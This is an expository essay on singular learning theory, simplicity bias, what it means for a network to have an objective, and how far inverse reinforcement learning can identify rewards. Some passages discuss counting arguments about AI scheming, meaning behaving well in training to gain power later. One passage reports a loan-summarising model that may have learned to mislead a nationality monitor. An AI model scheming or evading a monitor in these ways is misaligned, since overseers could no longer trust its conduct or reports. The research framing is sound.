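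Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that real networks are mostly in this situation. The amount of data needed to guarantee that the formula is accurate can grow exponentially with the number of weights, and real networks have very many. Weight matrices in trained networks also stretch different directions by gradually decreasing amounts, with no clear break between the directions that matter and those that do not. In a simplified problem, factorising such a matrix, Vaintrob finds that treating the small values as zero gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy. Vaintrob is criticising the theory's explanation, and still thinks that many of the quantities its proponents measure in networks are informative.

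Researchers therefore cannot derive exact formulas for large models, but they can use small networks to test the weaker claim that training favours functions that take up a large volume of weight space.

### Simplicity bias

In 2018, Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis drew random weights for a small network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. Some functions appeared again and again, though the same one would almost never have appeared twice if the random weights had spread evenly over all the possible functions. The functions that recurred tended to be simple ones, whose lists of outputs compress well.

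Two years later, Chris Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Joar Skalse and Louis compared random sampling with training. They estimated how often stochastic gradient descent finds a particular function, counting two networks as computing the same function if they labelled a set of test examples identically. These frequencies correlated closely with estimates of the Bayesian posterior. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) sums up this work as showing that the probability that random weights compute a function falls roughly exponentially with the function's complexity, and that training resembles a random draw from the weights that fit the data.

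Later experiments had more mixed results. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues reported in 2023 that networks found without gradient descent, for example by guessing weights until some fitted a small training set, could generalise about as well as trained ones. In 2024, Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein found that, with little training data, making a network wider improved generalisation because of stochastic gradient descent, not because good solutions took up more of the weight space. Making it deeper worsened generalisation in both random and trained networks. How much of the weight space a solution takes up therefore explains only some of training's preferences.

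There is also a general reason to expect some simplicity bias. A commenter on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* notes that if random weights give a function with probability p, one can describe that function by specifying the architecture and adding about log₂(1/p) bits, or about three bits when p is 1/8. Common functions therefore have short descriptions, as long as the architecture does too. But the same argument applies to polynomials, and many simple functions can still be rare. It does not explain why neural networks do so well, which Louis (2025) still calls the central theoretical conundrum.

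### The dispute over singular learning theory

Skalse accepts that neural networks favour simple functions but denies that singular learning theory explains why. A low learning coefficient (λ) means that many nearby weight settings perform almost as well, but whether the functions with low λ are simple depends on how the network maps weights to functions.

Skalse's example is a polynomial with 15 parameters, in which the coefficient of x⁴ is a single parameter, the coefficient of x³ is a product of two, and so on up to the constant term, a product of five. The only data point is (1, 1), which f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ both fit. According to Skalse, x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient (λ) although it is less simple than the constant function. This is wrong because every solution has λ = 1/2. The loss depends only on f(1), and changing the coefficient of x⁴ always changes f(1) by the same amount,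 so near every solution the loss behaves like the square of a single variable.

A working example is f(x) = (1 + θ³)x. The function x occurs at θ = 0, where the loss is proportional to θ⁶ and λ = 1/6. The zero function occurs at θ = −1, where the loss is approximately proportional to (θ + 1)² and λ = 1/2. The model is therefore biased towards x over zero, and an observer who equated low λ with simplicity would wrongly conclude that x is the simpler function.

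In the discussion below the post, Murfet concedes that such models exist, and describes λ as the information needed to refine a nearly correct setting within a given model. This need not match the length of the shortest program for the function. Murfet also separates the question of how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all from the question of why neural networks in particular do. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to answering the first but does not yet answer the second, and Skalse agrees that this was the criticism.

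Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected to the post's separate claim that the theory ignores the map from parameters to functions. In fact, λ is calculated from that map, the prior and the true distribution. Forré adds that the theory does predict generalisation for Bayesian learners, because their expected error on new data is about λ/n. With n = 10,000, that is 0.0001 nats for λ = 1 and 0.00005 nats for λ = 1/2.

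Other commenters thought that Skalse's polynomial was unlike a neural network, where simple functions often leave more weights free. For instance, when two neighbouring straight pieces of a ReLU network's function line up, the boundary between them can move without changing the function. Skalse accepted that low λ probably goes with simplicity in neural networks, but maintained that this comes from their architecture and not from the general theory.

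### Counting arguments about goals

Simplicity bias became important in an argument about whether AI systems will *scheme*, meaning behave well in training in order to gain power later. In a 2023 report, Joe Carlsmith discussed the argument that schemers are likely because almost any long-term goal could give a system a reason to do well in training, while relatively few goals are the ones developers want. He put more trust in a looser version, in which the many possible ways to be a schemer justify giving scheming a substantial probability unless something about training counts against it.

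Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks never generalise. A network can label 100 new images as cats or dogs in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, all compatible with the training data, but only one is completely correct. Yet trained networks label most new images correctly, so weighting every function equally is a bad way to predict what training finds.

Evan Hubinger answered that counting arguments should count implementations, such as programs or weight settings, rather than functions. A function that memorises the training data and then behaves arbitrarily needs a long list of special cases, so relatively few settings implement it. Counting settings therefore does not predict that networks will overfit, so the success of neural networks is not evidence against this kind of counting argument.

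In the nine-setting network, the proportion with a perfect-square slope (1, 4 or 9) depends on whether we count functions or settings. It is one half of the functions (three of six) but only one third of the settings (three of nine).

Hubinger is right about what to count, at least if training resembles random sampling. But counting conceivable goals doesn't count weight settings either, since some goals may correspond to a large volume of weights and others to none that the architecture can reach. The free-energy formula also suggests that the number of regions matters less than it seems to. At n = 10,000, it takes about 100 separate regions with λ = 1 to match the probability of a single region with λ = 1/2 and the same loss. At n = 1,000,000, it takes about 1,000. Depending on the volumes, many goals that lead to scheming could therefore have more or less total probability than one goal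 that doesn't.

No one has measured these volumes for a large model. Doing so would require a way to tell which weights have which goal, and the counting argument assumes that this can be done. Belrose and Pope's objection refutes the case for weighting functions or goals equally, but it does not show that most of the relevant weight space contains no schemers.

Even an accurate prior over weights would only rank the candidates. In the network with two outputs, if the odds were 100 to 1, the less likely setting would still have a probability of about 1%, and both settings would still compute the same function. An observer who knew only that function could say which mechanism was more likely, but would have to look inside the network to find out which it used. An observer who already has the weights does not need the prior to identify them. Simplicity might also help to choose between objectives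 that explain the same behaviour, but the simpler objective could be the wrong one.

Watanabe, quoted by Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, concludes more pessimistically that checking a parameter cannot reveal whether learning followed the designer's intention, because the parameter's role in such models is not unique. Non-uniqueness alone does not establish this, because a given set of weights still determines one function and one mechanism.

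## What it means to say that a network has an objective

Two networks can give the same output for every input and have different mechanisms. Whether they can have different objectives depends on what "objective" means, and researchers use the word in at least three senses. A *behavioural objective* depends only on what the system does across all inputs. A *represented objective* is one that an internal component encodes and the system uses to choose its outputs. An *attributed objective* is one that an observer assigns to the system because it explains and predicts the system's behaviour well.

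A thermostat set to 20 degrees has an objective in all three senses. It keeps the room near 20 degrees, the position of its dial encodes that temperature and controls when the heating comes on, and anyone who treats it as aiming for 20 degrees will predict its behavior correctly. Other systems have an objective in only some of these senses.

### Behavioural objectives

Adam Shimi, an AI safety researcher, has argued that goal-directedness depends only on behaviour, so two systems that act alike in every situation are equally goal-directed, even if their internals differ. People ask whether an AI system pursues goals mainly because they want to know whether it will be safe and useful, and both depend on what it does. A definition that treated two systems with the same behaviour differently would distinguish between systems that are equally dangerous.

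In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi adds that this is not behaviourism, the view that psychology can do without beliefs and desires. Shimi also accepts that examining a system's structure is probably the only practical way to find out what it will do. On this view, the structure is evidence that a system is goal-directed, but not part of what makes it goal-directed.

A network's goal could be an internal cause of dangerous behaviour. That would be a reason to define the goal by its internal features, even though the danger lies entirely in the behaviour. Similarly, whether a car stops in time depends only on how it moves, but worn brake pads are an internal condition that can prevent that, and a mechanic can identify them without driving the car.

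One advantage of a behavioural definition is that researchers can turn it into a measurement. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of predicting a policy's actions. The first treats every action as equally likely. The second assumes the system pursues a given *utility function*, which scores outcomes, at whatever level of competence best fits its behaviour. For each level of competence, the second method uses the most random policy that achieves it, so that it assumes as little as possible.

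In the simplest example, a piece of cheese is equally likely to be to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. A prediction that gives each direction a probability of ½ has an average log-probability of log ½, or −0.69. A prediction that assumes the mouse is seeking the cheese and succeeds 80% of the time has an average of 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's score. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves.

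A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because reversing a utility function does not change the score. The score therefore measures how strongly the mouse's behaviour depends on the cheese, and a separate check is needed to tell whether the mouse seeks or avoids it.

MacDermott and colleagues also tested agents in a small grid with a rewarded region. When they enlarged the region, the score for the environment's own reward fell, because more policies would have done well by accident. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the agents went to the nearest rewarded squares, as if they valued only those. So the utility function that best predicts a policy can be narrower than the reward the policy maximises.

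*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines a system's behavioural objective as whatever perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from its behaviour. The main difficulty with behavioural objectives is that every system, including any neural network, has a trivial one. A bottle cap, for example, has the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, with a score of 1 if it does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise.

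The mouse measure has this problem too, since every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions. To avoid this, MacDermott and colleagues measure goal-directedness towards chosen variables that exclude the actions, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. The choice matters. If a system pursues something that nobody thought to include, its score can be misleadingly low. (Even with sensible variables, several reward functions can fit the same policy, which is a central problem in inferring an objective from behaviour.)

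### Represented objectives

Hubinger and colleagues prefer a definition based on a system's internal workings. They call a system an *optimiser* if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective function it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. If training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, they call the network a *mesa-optimiser* and its internal objective the *mesa-objective*.

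Hubinger and colleagues use TreeQN as an example of how such a network could work. TreeQN evaluates an action by looking ahead through a tree of predicted states. Its programmers built in this search, but Hubinger and colleagues argue that a network could learn something similar. That network's mesa-objective would then help explain what it did in unfamiliar situations, because it would use that objective to compare plans there too.

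Language agents are programs that use a language model to act and that keep a written memory. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) suggests that the best candidate for an agent's desire for some outcome is a sentence in its memory that begins "You desire that". Anyone can read the sentence, and editing it may change what the agent pursues. Because this objective is stored in memory rather than in the weights, two agents with the same weights can have different goals.

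One proposal for finding a goal that isn't written in words is to define it as the smallest set of parameters that would have to change for the system to pursue something else just as competently. In a thermostat, that is the dial setting. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley contains no such parameters, since making it settle elsewhere would require reshaping the valley. A lookup table is more like the valley, because redirecting it means rewriting most of its entries.

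The proposal needs a way to distinguish goals from beliefs. Suppose a robot drives to the kitchen to recharge, and someone edits its map so that the charger appears in the hall. The robot now drives competently to the hall, although its goal has not changed. When it is unclear what an edit changed, we can watch what the robot does after finding no charger in the hall. If it keeps looking, the edit changed a belief, but if it stays there, the edit probably changed the goal.

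Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, explains why the distinction between beliefs and goals matters for safety. A system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal, even if both represent the same event. Finding which concepts are active is not enough to identify a goal either, since a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing an instruction not to kill humans.

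Represented objectives are hardest to find in systems that work without search. Hubinger and colleagues point out that plants follow heuristics that evolution selected, and do not try to achieve anything. A network could similarly contain thousands of rules of thumb that together steer events towards an outcome that no component encodes. Such a network would have no represented objective, but it might be as dangerous as one that did. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is sufficient to produce coherent objectives, but acknowledge that nobody knows whether it is sufficient or necessary.

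### Attributed objectives

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term *intentional stance* for predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent. An observer works out what the system ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Someone playing against a chess computer can predict its moves without knowing its program, by assuming that the computer wants to win and will see an obvious threat.

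Donald Davidson and David Lewis asked a related question in the 1970s under the name *radical interpretation*. As Chalmers recounts, Lewis imagined that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system and must work out his beliefs, desires and language from that. Davidson allowed the interpreter to use only Karl's behaviour, while Lewis also allowed what goes on inside him.

An interpreter of Davidson's kind has only black-box access to a network. It therefore has no basis for assigning different objectives to two networks that compute the same function, though an interpreter of Lewis's kind might find one.

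Chalmers proposes a version of Lewis's project for AI, which he calls propositional interpretability. The task is to work out a network's *propositional attitudes*, such as believing that it is raining or wanting it to rain, from its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and relevant facts about its environment. The long-term aim is a "thought log" of these attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

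Producing such a log would require a theory of what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another. Most theories appeal to information, use or both. On an information principle, a state represents cats if it tends to be active when cats are present. On a use principle, what a state represents depends on what it causes. Roughly, a system wants an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true. Chalmers thinks neither principle is enough alone, and notes that current methods handle belief-like states better than goals.

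Some philosophers hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) describe this view, called interpretationism, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* They stress that it allows very simple creatures to have such attitudes and does not require consciousness.

An attributed objective can be real rather than a useful fiction. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have applied interpretationism to the question of what ChatGPT wants. In a discussion on the pauldfr newsletter, Goldstein says that desires exist if and only if they belong to the best theory of behaviour, just as tectonic plates exist if and only if they belong to the best theory of geology. On this view, desires are as real as the plates, even if no structured internal representation corresponds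 to them.

Goldstein and Lederman also treat each conversation with a language model as a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. If they are right, a set of weights may not have a single objective, and it would be better to ask what objective the weights produce in a particular conversation.

Attributing an objective to a system is hardest to justify when two interpretations explain its behaviour equally well, or when a good interpretation seems to fit a system that has nothing like a mind. Ned Block described an example of the second problem in 1981.

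### Block's lookup table

Block imagined a machine that holds a typed conversation of limited length. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation of that length. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that sentence and prints the next line. When the person replies, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine converses as well as an intelligent person, but it only retrieves answers that people prepared. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, not only on the behaviour itself.

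The table could also imitate someone with a goal, such as a negotiator trying to get a low price. It would then have the same objective as the negotiator in the behavioural sense, because it would make the same offers in every possible conversation. But it would have no represented objective, because its entries only record what to say next. None of them encodes a low price as a goal or helps choose between offers.

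Whether the table has an attributed objective is less clear. Taking the intentional stance predicts its offers perfectly, so an interpreter who uses only behaviour should say that it wants a low price. But the best explanation of those offers involves the people who wrote the entries, just as the best explanation of a bottle cap's shape involves its designer. An interpretationist who requires good explanations as well as good predictions could deny that the table wants anything, and so could Lewis's interpreter.

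How much this matters is debatable. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible strings of 100 tokens, so nobody could build a lookup table with an answer for each one. One could reasonably argue that we will never meet two generally intelligent systems with identical behaviour and completely different internals, and that our concepts need not cover such a case.

The same split between behaviour and mechanism occurs in simple machines. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* gives the example of finite automata, which read symbols and move between states. A deterministic automaton has one possible next state at each step, while a nondeterministic one may have several. A deterministic automaton that emulates a nondeterministic one counts as nondeterministic by its behaviour but deterministic by its mechanism. Tables are also feasible for small tasks,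 such as the modular addition task, which has only 3,481 sums.

### When the function determines the objective

To relate these senses to the realisation map, let G be a rule that assigns an objective, possibly "none", to each weight setting θ. We want to know when someone could work out G(θ) from the function f_θ without seeing the weights.

**Lemma.** There is a rule H that assigns an objective to each function in the image of μ, with G(θ) = H(μ(θ)) for every θ, if and only if G(θ) = G(θ′) whenever μ(θ) = μ(θ′).

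*Proof.* Suppose such a rule H exists, and let θ and θ′ be in the same fibre. Then μ(θ) = μ(θ′), so G(θ) = H(μ(θ)) = H(μ(θ′)) = G(θ′), and G is constant on the fibre.

Conversely, suppose G is constant on every fibre. For each function f in the image, pick any θ that computes f and let H(f) = G(θ). At least one such θ exists, because f is in the image, and the choice makes no difference, because G has the same value throughout the fibre. Then H(μ(θ)) = G(θ) for every θ. ∎

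In the one-unit network a·ReLU(wx) with positive w, for example, the product aw is constant on every fibre and a is not, so the function determines aw but not a. (The lemma is about information. Even when H exists, it may be impractical to compute.)

Suppose a delivery robot chooses between routes A and B. Its network receives the driving time and waiting time for each route, and the robot takes A if the output is positive and B if it is negative. Here are two settings of the weights for the same architecture, which has four inputs, two hidden units and no activation function.

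| Network | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals | A's driving time + A's waiting time | B's driving time + B's waiting time | Second unit − first unit |
| Differences | B's driving time − A's driving time | B's waiting time − A's waiting time | First unit + second unit |

Suppose A takes 10 minutes of driving and 5 of waiting, and B takes 8 of driving and 9 of waiting. The totals network computes 17 − 15 = 2, and the differences network computes −2 + 4 = 2. They agree on every input, since both output B's total time minus A's. But they are not relabelled copies of each other, because setting the first hidden unit to zero in the differences network makes the robot ignore driving time, and zeroing any single hidden unit in the totals network does not have this effect.

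Under one possible rule, any network that always chooses the quicker route has the objective of minimising total time. Under another, a network has that objective only if its hidden units encode each route's total time and it compares those totals.

| Network | Objective under the behavioural rule | Objective under the representational rule |
|---|---|---|
| Totals | Minimise total time | Minimise total time |
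| Differences | Minimise total time | None |

The first rule gives the same answer for all the weights in this fibre, but the second does not. By the lemma, nobody could apply the second rule correctly from the robot's choices or even from the exact outputs, but someone with the weights could.

Other rules of each kind are possible. A broader representational rule might count the output itself as a representation of the difference in total time. Both networks would then get the same objective, and knowing the function would be enough to determine it for this pair. Whether G is constant on fibres therefore depends on the details of the definition, not just on whether the definition is "internal".

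The proposal about the smallest change also treats the two robots differently. We can make the differences robot minimise driving time alone by changing one weight, the outgoing weight of the second hidden unit, from 1 to 0. To do the same for the totals robot, we have to change at least two weights, for instance by removing A's waiting time from the first unit and B's from the second.

### Ignoring mere relabelling

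A rule based on a network's internals can also separate networks whose differences don't matter. Suppose the robot uses exactly two units of fuel per minute, whether it is driving or waiting. If we double the incoming weights of both hidden units in the totals network and halve their outgoing weights, the function stays the same, but the hidden units now contain each route's fuel consumption instead of its time. The two networks differ only in scale, so this change is no reason to conclude that the original robot aims to save time and the new one to save fuel.

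A sensible rule should therefore give the same objective to any two networks that differ only by relabelling. This requirement is weaker than the one in the lemma. Relabelled copies compute the same function, so they share a fibre, but a fibre can also contain networks with different mechanisms, such as the totals and differences networks. The rule must give all copies of the same network the same objective, but it may give the totals network a different objective from the differences network.

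A definition based on the smallest number of weights that must change fails this requirement in transformers. Rotating the residual stream changes its coordinates but not the function the network computes. If the stream is 4,096 wide, a change to one entry of a matrix that writes to it can become a change to 4,096 entries in the rotated copy. The rank of the change, which is the number of independent directions it involves, remains 1. A definition that measured the size of a change by its rank would therefore meet the requirement under this rotation.

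For some networks, the requirement implies that the function determines the objective, even under a rule that defines objectives by internal components. By Vlačić and Bölcskei's theorem, tanh networks without surplus units that compute the same function differ only in the order and signs of their units. Each fibre among these networks therefore consists entirely of relabelled copies. Any rule that ignores relabelling is constant on such a fibre, and the result follows by the lemma.

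It follows that two tanh networks of this kind, one a planner and the other a lookup table, could not give exactly the same outputs for all real-valued inputs. They could still give the same answers in every conversation, because a conversation uses only a discrete set of inputs and a chatbot's answer usually means the text it selects, not the exact scores behind it. If we count networks as equivalent whenever they make the same choices in every situation that can occur, the equivalence classes are larger than the fibres of μ and can contain different mechanisms even for tanh networks. Deep ReLU networks can have different mechanisms within a single fibre of μ.

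### The argument from redundancy, premise by premise

Many weight settings compute the same function, and networks that compute the same function behave identically in every situation. These two facts are the premises of the simple argument that the weights cannot reveal one objective, but the conclusion follows only with a further premise about what an objective is.

Suppose first that a network's behaviour determines its objective. Weight settings that compute the same function then have the same objective, so someone who has one of the settings does not need to know which of the others training might have found.

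If objectives are represented inside the network, weights that compute the same function may have different objectives, as the two robots do under the stricter rule. The weights then contain information about the objective that we can't learn from behaviour. That is a reason to examine the weights, which is the opposite of the simple argument's conclusion.

Observers may attribute the same objective or different objectives to networks that compute the same function, depending on what evidence they are allowed to use. Observers who follow Davidson and apply the same standards should attribute the same objective to each network, while those who follow Lewis may not.

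The failure of μ to be injective does not make G ambiguous in any of these cases. Injectivity fails when two weight settings share one function, whereas G would be ambiguous if one weight setting had two objectives. Neither problem implies the other. The model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has an injective realisation map, yet it could still be unclear whether a system that used it to rank options had an objective, and which one. The one-unit network has infinitely many equivalent settings, but its slope has the same sign in all of them.

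The weights can also fail to determine an objective if what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, a widely held view in philosophy called *externalism*. Chalmers cites Hilary Putnam's example of a planet just like Earth except that a different chemical fills its seas. People there use the word "water" to refer to that chemical, even if their heads contain the same structures as ours. Likewise, two copies of one network, one on each planet, could have goals about different substances.

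If externalism is right, G must take the environment as a second input, just as it must take a language agent's memory or a chatbot's conversation. Chalmers suggests including environmental facts in the interpretation when we know them, and otherwise describing the goal in terms that fit both planets, such as "the clear liquid around here". The need for these extra inputs is unrelated to redundancy, because it arises even for a single setting of the weights.

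### Networks with no definite objective

So far, G has assigned every weight setting exactly one objective or none. A sceptic could object that there is often no fact about which of several similar objectives a network has. For example, if the delivery robot's fuel use is always exactly proportional to time, minimising one always minimises the other. Relabelling cannot make the robot switch from time to fuel, but this doesn't settle which of the two it was minimising.

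More facts might settle the question. On an information theory of representation, the answer depends on whether the robot's sensors respond to a clock or to a fuel gauge. On a theory based on the learning environment, it depends on what the hidden units tracked during training. But these facts could support different answers, or there might be no facts that favour either one.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that it is difficult to say what a current language model believes and wants, and that the question may not have a determinate answer. One of their examples is a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically. It might have planned to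 mislead the monitor, or it might have acquired a habit of describing some nationalities harshly, with no aim concerning the monitor.

Looking inside the network might not resolve such cases. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that the same internal state can fit several attitudes. A lawyer may accept, for the purposes of a trial, that a client is innocent without believing it. Belief and acceptance both guide action and have to fit with other commitments. Distinguishing them requires seeing whether the lawyer drops the assumption when the stakes or the setting change. A classifier that detects whether a network treats a sentence as true would not distinguish belief from acceptance.

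It is no easier to say when a system has a desire. Friedman and Duede discuss a list of eight typical features of a desire, which include acting to bring something about, taking pleasure in it, believing it to be good and noticing information about it. On this account, a system has the desire if it has enough of the features. The chess program in Chalmers's example might have some and lack others, and the list doesn't specify how many are enough.

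Others doubt that language models have any objectives of the relevant kind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the models cannot plausibly have the intentions needed to give their words literal meanings. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively.

The lemma can accommodate both kinds of sceptic. G can assign a network "none", or a set of objectives when no fact singles out one of them. For the delivery robot, the set might be {minimise time, minimise fuel}. The proof does not change, because it never assumes that G assigns a single objective. The function determines the set if and only if the set is the same for every network in the fibre.

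Chalmers replies that we can often avoid the dispute about minds. A thermostat has a goal in some useful sense even if it has no desires, and researchers can define similar "generalised" attitudes for AI systems. Chalmers also thinks that several notions are close to belief and desire, so some disputes about who really has them are partly about words. This reply works best when the aim is to predict and control a system. It helps less when the question is whether a model intends to deceive in the same sense as a person does.

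Similar objectives also tend to predict different behaviour in some situations. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden. It may want its owner to believe that it needs the toilet, or it may only have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at an owner who is obviously sceptical, the second explanation becomes more likely. They recommend testing language models the same way, by changing a model's situation and apparent beliefs and seeing how its actions change. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also proposes interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store them.

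Friedman and Duede conclude that perfect access to a network's internals may be neither necessary nor sufficient to establish what it desires, and that research should start with behaviour across many realistic settings. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine both internal representations and dispositions to act. Someone who has the weights can gather both kinds of evidence, so they don't have to choose between them.

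## Inferring an objective from behaviour

An observer who knows an agent's complete policy may still not know its objective, because different reward functions can lead to the same policy. Like μ, the map from reward functions to policies is many-to-one, but this ambiguity would remain even if μ were injective.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) assumes that this behaviour is optimal. Economists might use such a method to predict how a bank's customers will react to a recession, assuming that the customers' circumstances change but their incentives stay the same.

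The usual model of the agent's situation is a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each transition. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The *return* is the total discounted reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and an optimal policy maximises expected return.

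Some reward functions fit any behaviour. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal. A reward function can also be made to fit any policy by giving 1 for the action the agent takes in each state and 0 for any other. Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy. They suggest choosing the reward function that makes the observed policy outperform the alternatives by as much as possible, which a computer can find efficiently. This excludes the zero reward, but the agent may only slightly prefer what it does, so the function with the widest margin may not be the agent's own.

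### Potential shaping

Even reward functions that look like reasonable objectives can be impossible to tell apart from behaviour. Suppose an agent with discount factor γ = 0.5 starts in state s₀. If it goes left, the episode ends with a reward of 1. If it goes right, it gets 0 and reaches s₁, where its only move ends the episode with a reward of 3. The agent goes right, because the return is 0 + 0.5·3 = 1.5, compared with 1 for going left.

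Now let φ be any function that gives each state a number, with φ = 0 once the episode has ended. Replace the reward R for moving from s to s′ with

R′ = R + γφ(s′) − φ(s).

This change is called *potential shaping*. To see its effect, add up the discounted rewards along a path s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. The extra terms are

(γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)) + γ(γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)) + … + γⁿ⁻¹(γφ(sₙ) − φ(sₙ₋₁)).

The agent gains γφ(s₁) when it arrives at s₁ and loses the same amount when it leaves. The same is true of every other state between s₀ and sₙ, so only γⁿφ(sₙ) − φ(s₀) remains. The first term is zero if the episode has ended, and it shrinks to zero if the path continues for ever. The return of every path from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, −φ(s₀), so the same path is still best.

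In the example, let φ(s₁) = 4 and let φ be 0 elsewhere.

| | Under R | Under R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for going left from s₀ | 1 | 1 |
| Reward for going right from s₀ | 0 | 0 + 0.5·4 = 2 |
| Reward for the move from s₁ | 3 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| Return from going left | 1 | 1 |
| Return from going right | 0 + 0.5·3 = 1.5 | 2 + 0.5·(−1) = 1.5 |

Under R, the agent passes through s₁ to collect a reward at the end. Under R′, it receives a reward for reaching s₁ and a penalty for leaving. R and R′ differ in what the agent values, but they predict the same choice.

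Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) worked out exactly how much of the reward function remains undetermined by the policy of an agent that maximises reward plus a bonus for varying its actions. With n states and k actions, a reward function that depends on the state and action consists of nk numbers. The policy contains only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers, one per state. For any choice of the returns the agent expects from each state, exactly one reward function produces both those returns and the observed policy.

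### When the environment changes

Suppose an agent can either take a certain reward of 0.8 or gamble on an action that leads to state A or state B with equal chance and then ends the episode. One reward function gives 2 for A and 0 for B, and another gives 0 for A and 2 for B. The gamble has an expected reward of 1 under both functions, so an agent with either one will gamble. If the chance of A rises to 90% and the agent knows it, the gamble is worth 1.8 under the first function and 0.2 under the second, so an agent with the first function still gambles, while an agent with the second takes the certain 0.8.

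*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of change *S′-redistribution*, where S′ is the next state. It moves reward between an action's possible next states without changing the action's expected reward.

Even a small change in the odds can matter if the rewards are large. The pairs (1001, −999) and (−999, 1001) also average 1. If the chance of A becomes 51%, the gamble is worth 21 under the first pair and −19 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that a suitable redistribution can give any expected reward to every action whose odds have changed. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. They show that two reward functions that fit the same policy can be at distance 1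 in the new environment, however small the change in the odds.

This is a worst case. If we know the rewards for A and B both lie between 0 and 2, the gamble at 51% must be worth between 0.98 and 1.02. If we know the reward depends only on the current state and action, S′-redistribution is impossible. But we can't get such limits from the observed policy.

Potential shaping doesn't affect which action is best when the odds change, but it can when the discount rate changes. If γ in the table's example falls to 0.2, going right is worth 0.2·3 = 0.6 under R, so the agent should go left. Under R′, going right is worth 2 − 0.2 = 1.8, so the agent should still go right. The shaping terms cancelled at the original γ only because R′ used the same discount rate as the agent.

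| Change to the reward function | Same environment | New odds | New discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying every reward by the same positive number | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| Potential shaping | Harmless | Harmless | Can change the best policy |
| S′-redistribution | Harmless | Can change the best policy | Harmless |

### How much ambiguity a use can tolerate

Whether an ambiguity matters depends on what we want to do with the reward function. Under a general test given by Skalse and colleagues, the data are sufficient for a purpose if every reward function that fits them gives the same answer for that purpose. This is the condition in the lemma about G, with reward functions in place of weights and the data in place of the network's function. For example, any reward function with the same optimal policy is enough to copy an agent in its present environment, but not to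 know the agent's motives.

An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its reward function than a perfect one. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent chooses an action with a probability that grows exponentially with the action's expected return. If the return is 1 for going left and 1.5 for going right, an agent with a standard amount of noise goes right about 62% of the time. An observer who knows the amount of noise can calculate from the 62% that the returns differ by 0.5. A perfect agent would go right every time, which would show that right has the higher return but not by how much.

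A Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward function up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. Skalse and Abate conclude that this is enough to rank all possible policies correctly as long as the environment stays the same. An optimal policy is not enough, except in the trivial case of a single state with two actions. For example, if three actions have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, the agent always takes the first, as it would if the rewards were 3, 1 and 2. Its behaviour therefore doesn't show which action it would take if the first became unavailable.

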